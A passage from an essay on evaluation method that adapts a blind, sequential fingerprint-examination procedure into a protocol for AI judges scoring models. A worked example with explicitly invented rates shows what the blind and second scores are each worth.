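2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone. She marks its features and notes how sure she is of each one. This prevents her from filling gaps in the print with details from the suspect's.
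3. She receives the suspect's print, compares the two and records her conclusion. The court can't lose her reading after this point, whatever she learns later.
4. If the comparison makes her doubt a feature she marked in step 2, she may change it only within set limits, and she keeps the original version. This prevents her from quietly adjusting the evidence until it fits.
5. The case manager may now show her other information, beginning with the most objective and least biasing. She records any change of opinion separately. This keeps the benefit of the sanity check, which permanent blinding would lose.
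6. A second examiner, who doesn't know the first one's conclusion, repeats the work. This prevents a mistake from surviving because the second examiner deferred to the first.

The fourth step matters because examiners often go back. Curley and colleagues note in their *Reply* that an examiner may repeat parts of a comparison to reach a better conclusion, and that ignoring this can badly distort the probabilities. The procedure doesn't protect against a shared failure, such as a print so distorted that it misleads both examiners.

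### A protocol for AI judges

A developer can use the same order when an AI judge scores a model that has already taken another test. In the running example, A's verdict is known and a judge model has to interpret test B.

1. **Plan.** Before testing begins, the developer names one person or model to combine the results. She also lists what B's judge needs to interpret the test, such as the scoring instructions and the task that the model received.
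2. **Blind score.** The judge receives this material and nothing about A. The developer leaves A's verdict out of the prompt, since telling a judge to ignore an earlier score doesn't work reliably. She also sends models that passed A and models that failed it in random order, so that the judge can't infer A's verdict from the timing. She then locks the score.
3. **Disclosure and second score.** A fresh copy of the judge receives the same material along with A's verdict. It gives its own score and identifies the passages that support it.
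4. **Record.** For each score, the developer stores the version of the judge, the full prompt and the earlier results that the prompt contained.
5. **Combination.** The person or model named in step 1 receives A's result, both of B's scores and the record. The blind score is B's contribution. The second score can refine it but doesn't count as another independent test.

A narrow rule limits what the judge may use, but whoever combines the results should follow the original requirement and use everything.

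To see what the two scores are worth, suppose the developer tests 2,000 models, half of them faulty, and 900 sound models and 100 faulty ones pass A. Suppose also that telling B's judge about the pass never changes a score of "no fault", but changes "fault" to "no fault" for half of the sound models and a fifth of the faulty ones. The table shows the models that passed A, with the developer's earlier payoffs.

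| Blind score | Second score | Sound | Faulty | Probability that the model is sound | Value of releasing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | no fault | 630 | 30 | 95.5% | +180 |
| fault | no fault | 135 | 14 | 90.6% | −75 |
| fault | fault | 135 | 56 | 70.7% | −705 |

A developer who kept only the second score couldn't tell the first two groups apart. Across both groups, a model is 94.6% likely to be sound, just above her threshold of 93.75%, so she would release all 809 models and gain 105. If she also had the blind score, she would release only the first group and gain 180.

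The second score is useful too, because it divides the 340 models on which A and the blind score disagree. Suppose she can run test C, which is right 80% of the time and conditionally independent of the other results. Without the second score, she would run C on all 340 models, and releasing those that passed would gain her only 6. With it, she can run C on only the 149 models in the second row and gain 66. The second score helps because the judge changed its mistakes more often than its correct scores, and it would be worthless if the judge had changed both equally often.

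Giving every model a second score doubles the number of judge runs. The developer can avoid most of the extra runs by requesting a second score only when a model has passed A and the blind score is "fault", which happens for 17% of all models. She will also need to repeat some blind scores several times, since a judge's answers vary by chance and she could mistake this variation for an effect of A's verdict. Someone has to decide what context is necessary, and a judge that receives too little may misread the test. The protocol is more expensive with human testers, because a person can't forget an earlier result, so a laboratory has to find someone else to give a new blind score.

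None of the experiments on AI judges described earlier tested this whole sequence. They show that an earlier score can change a judge's report, but not how often a judge that sees a real earlier verdict corrects its own mistakes or abandons a correct score. The rates in the example are invented. Nobody has shown that the passages a judge cites are what changed its score.

The last step is also uncertain if a model combines the results. Even the best models in Shao and colleagues' experiment often missed the correct answer when the prompt described the dependence only in words, as the record in this protocol would. A developer could test the protocol on models where she has planted faults. She could then compare the release decisions she would make using the blind scores alone, the second scores alone, and both.
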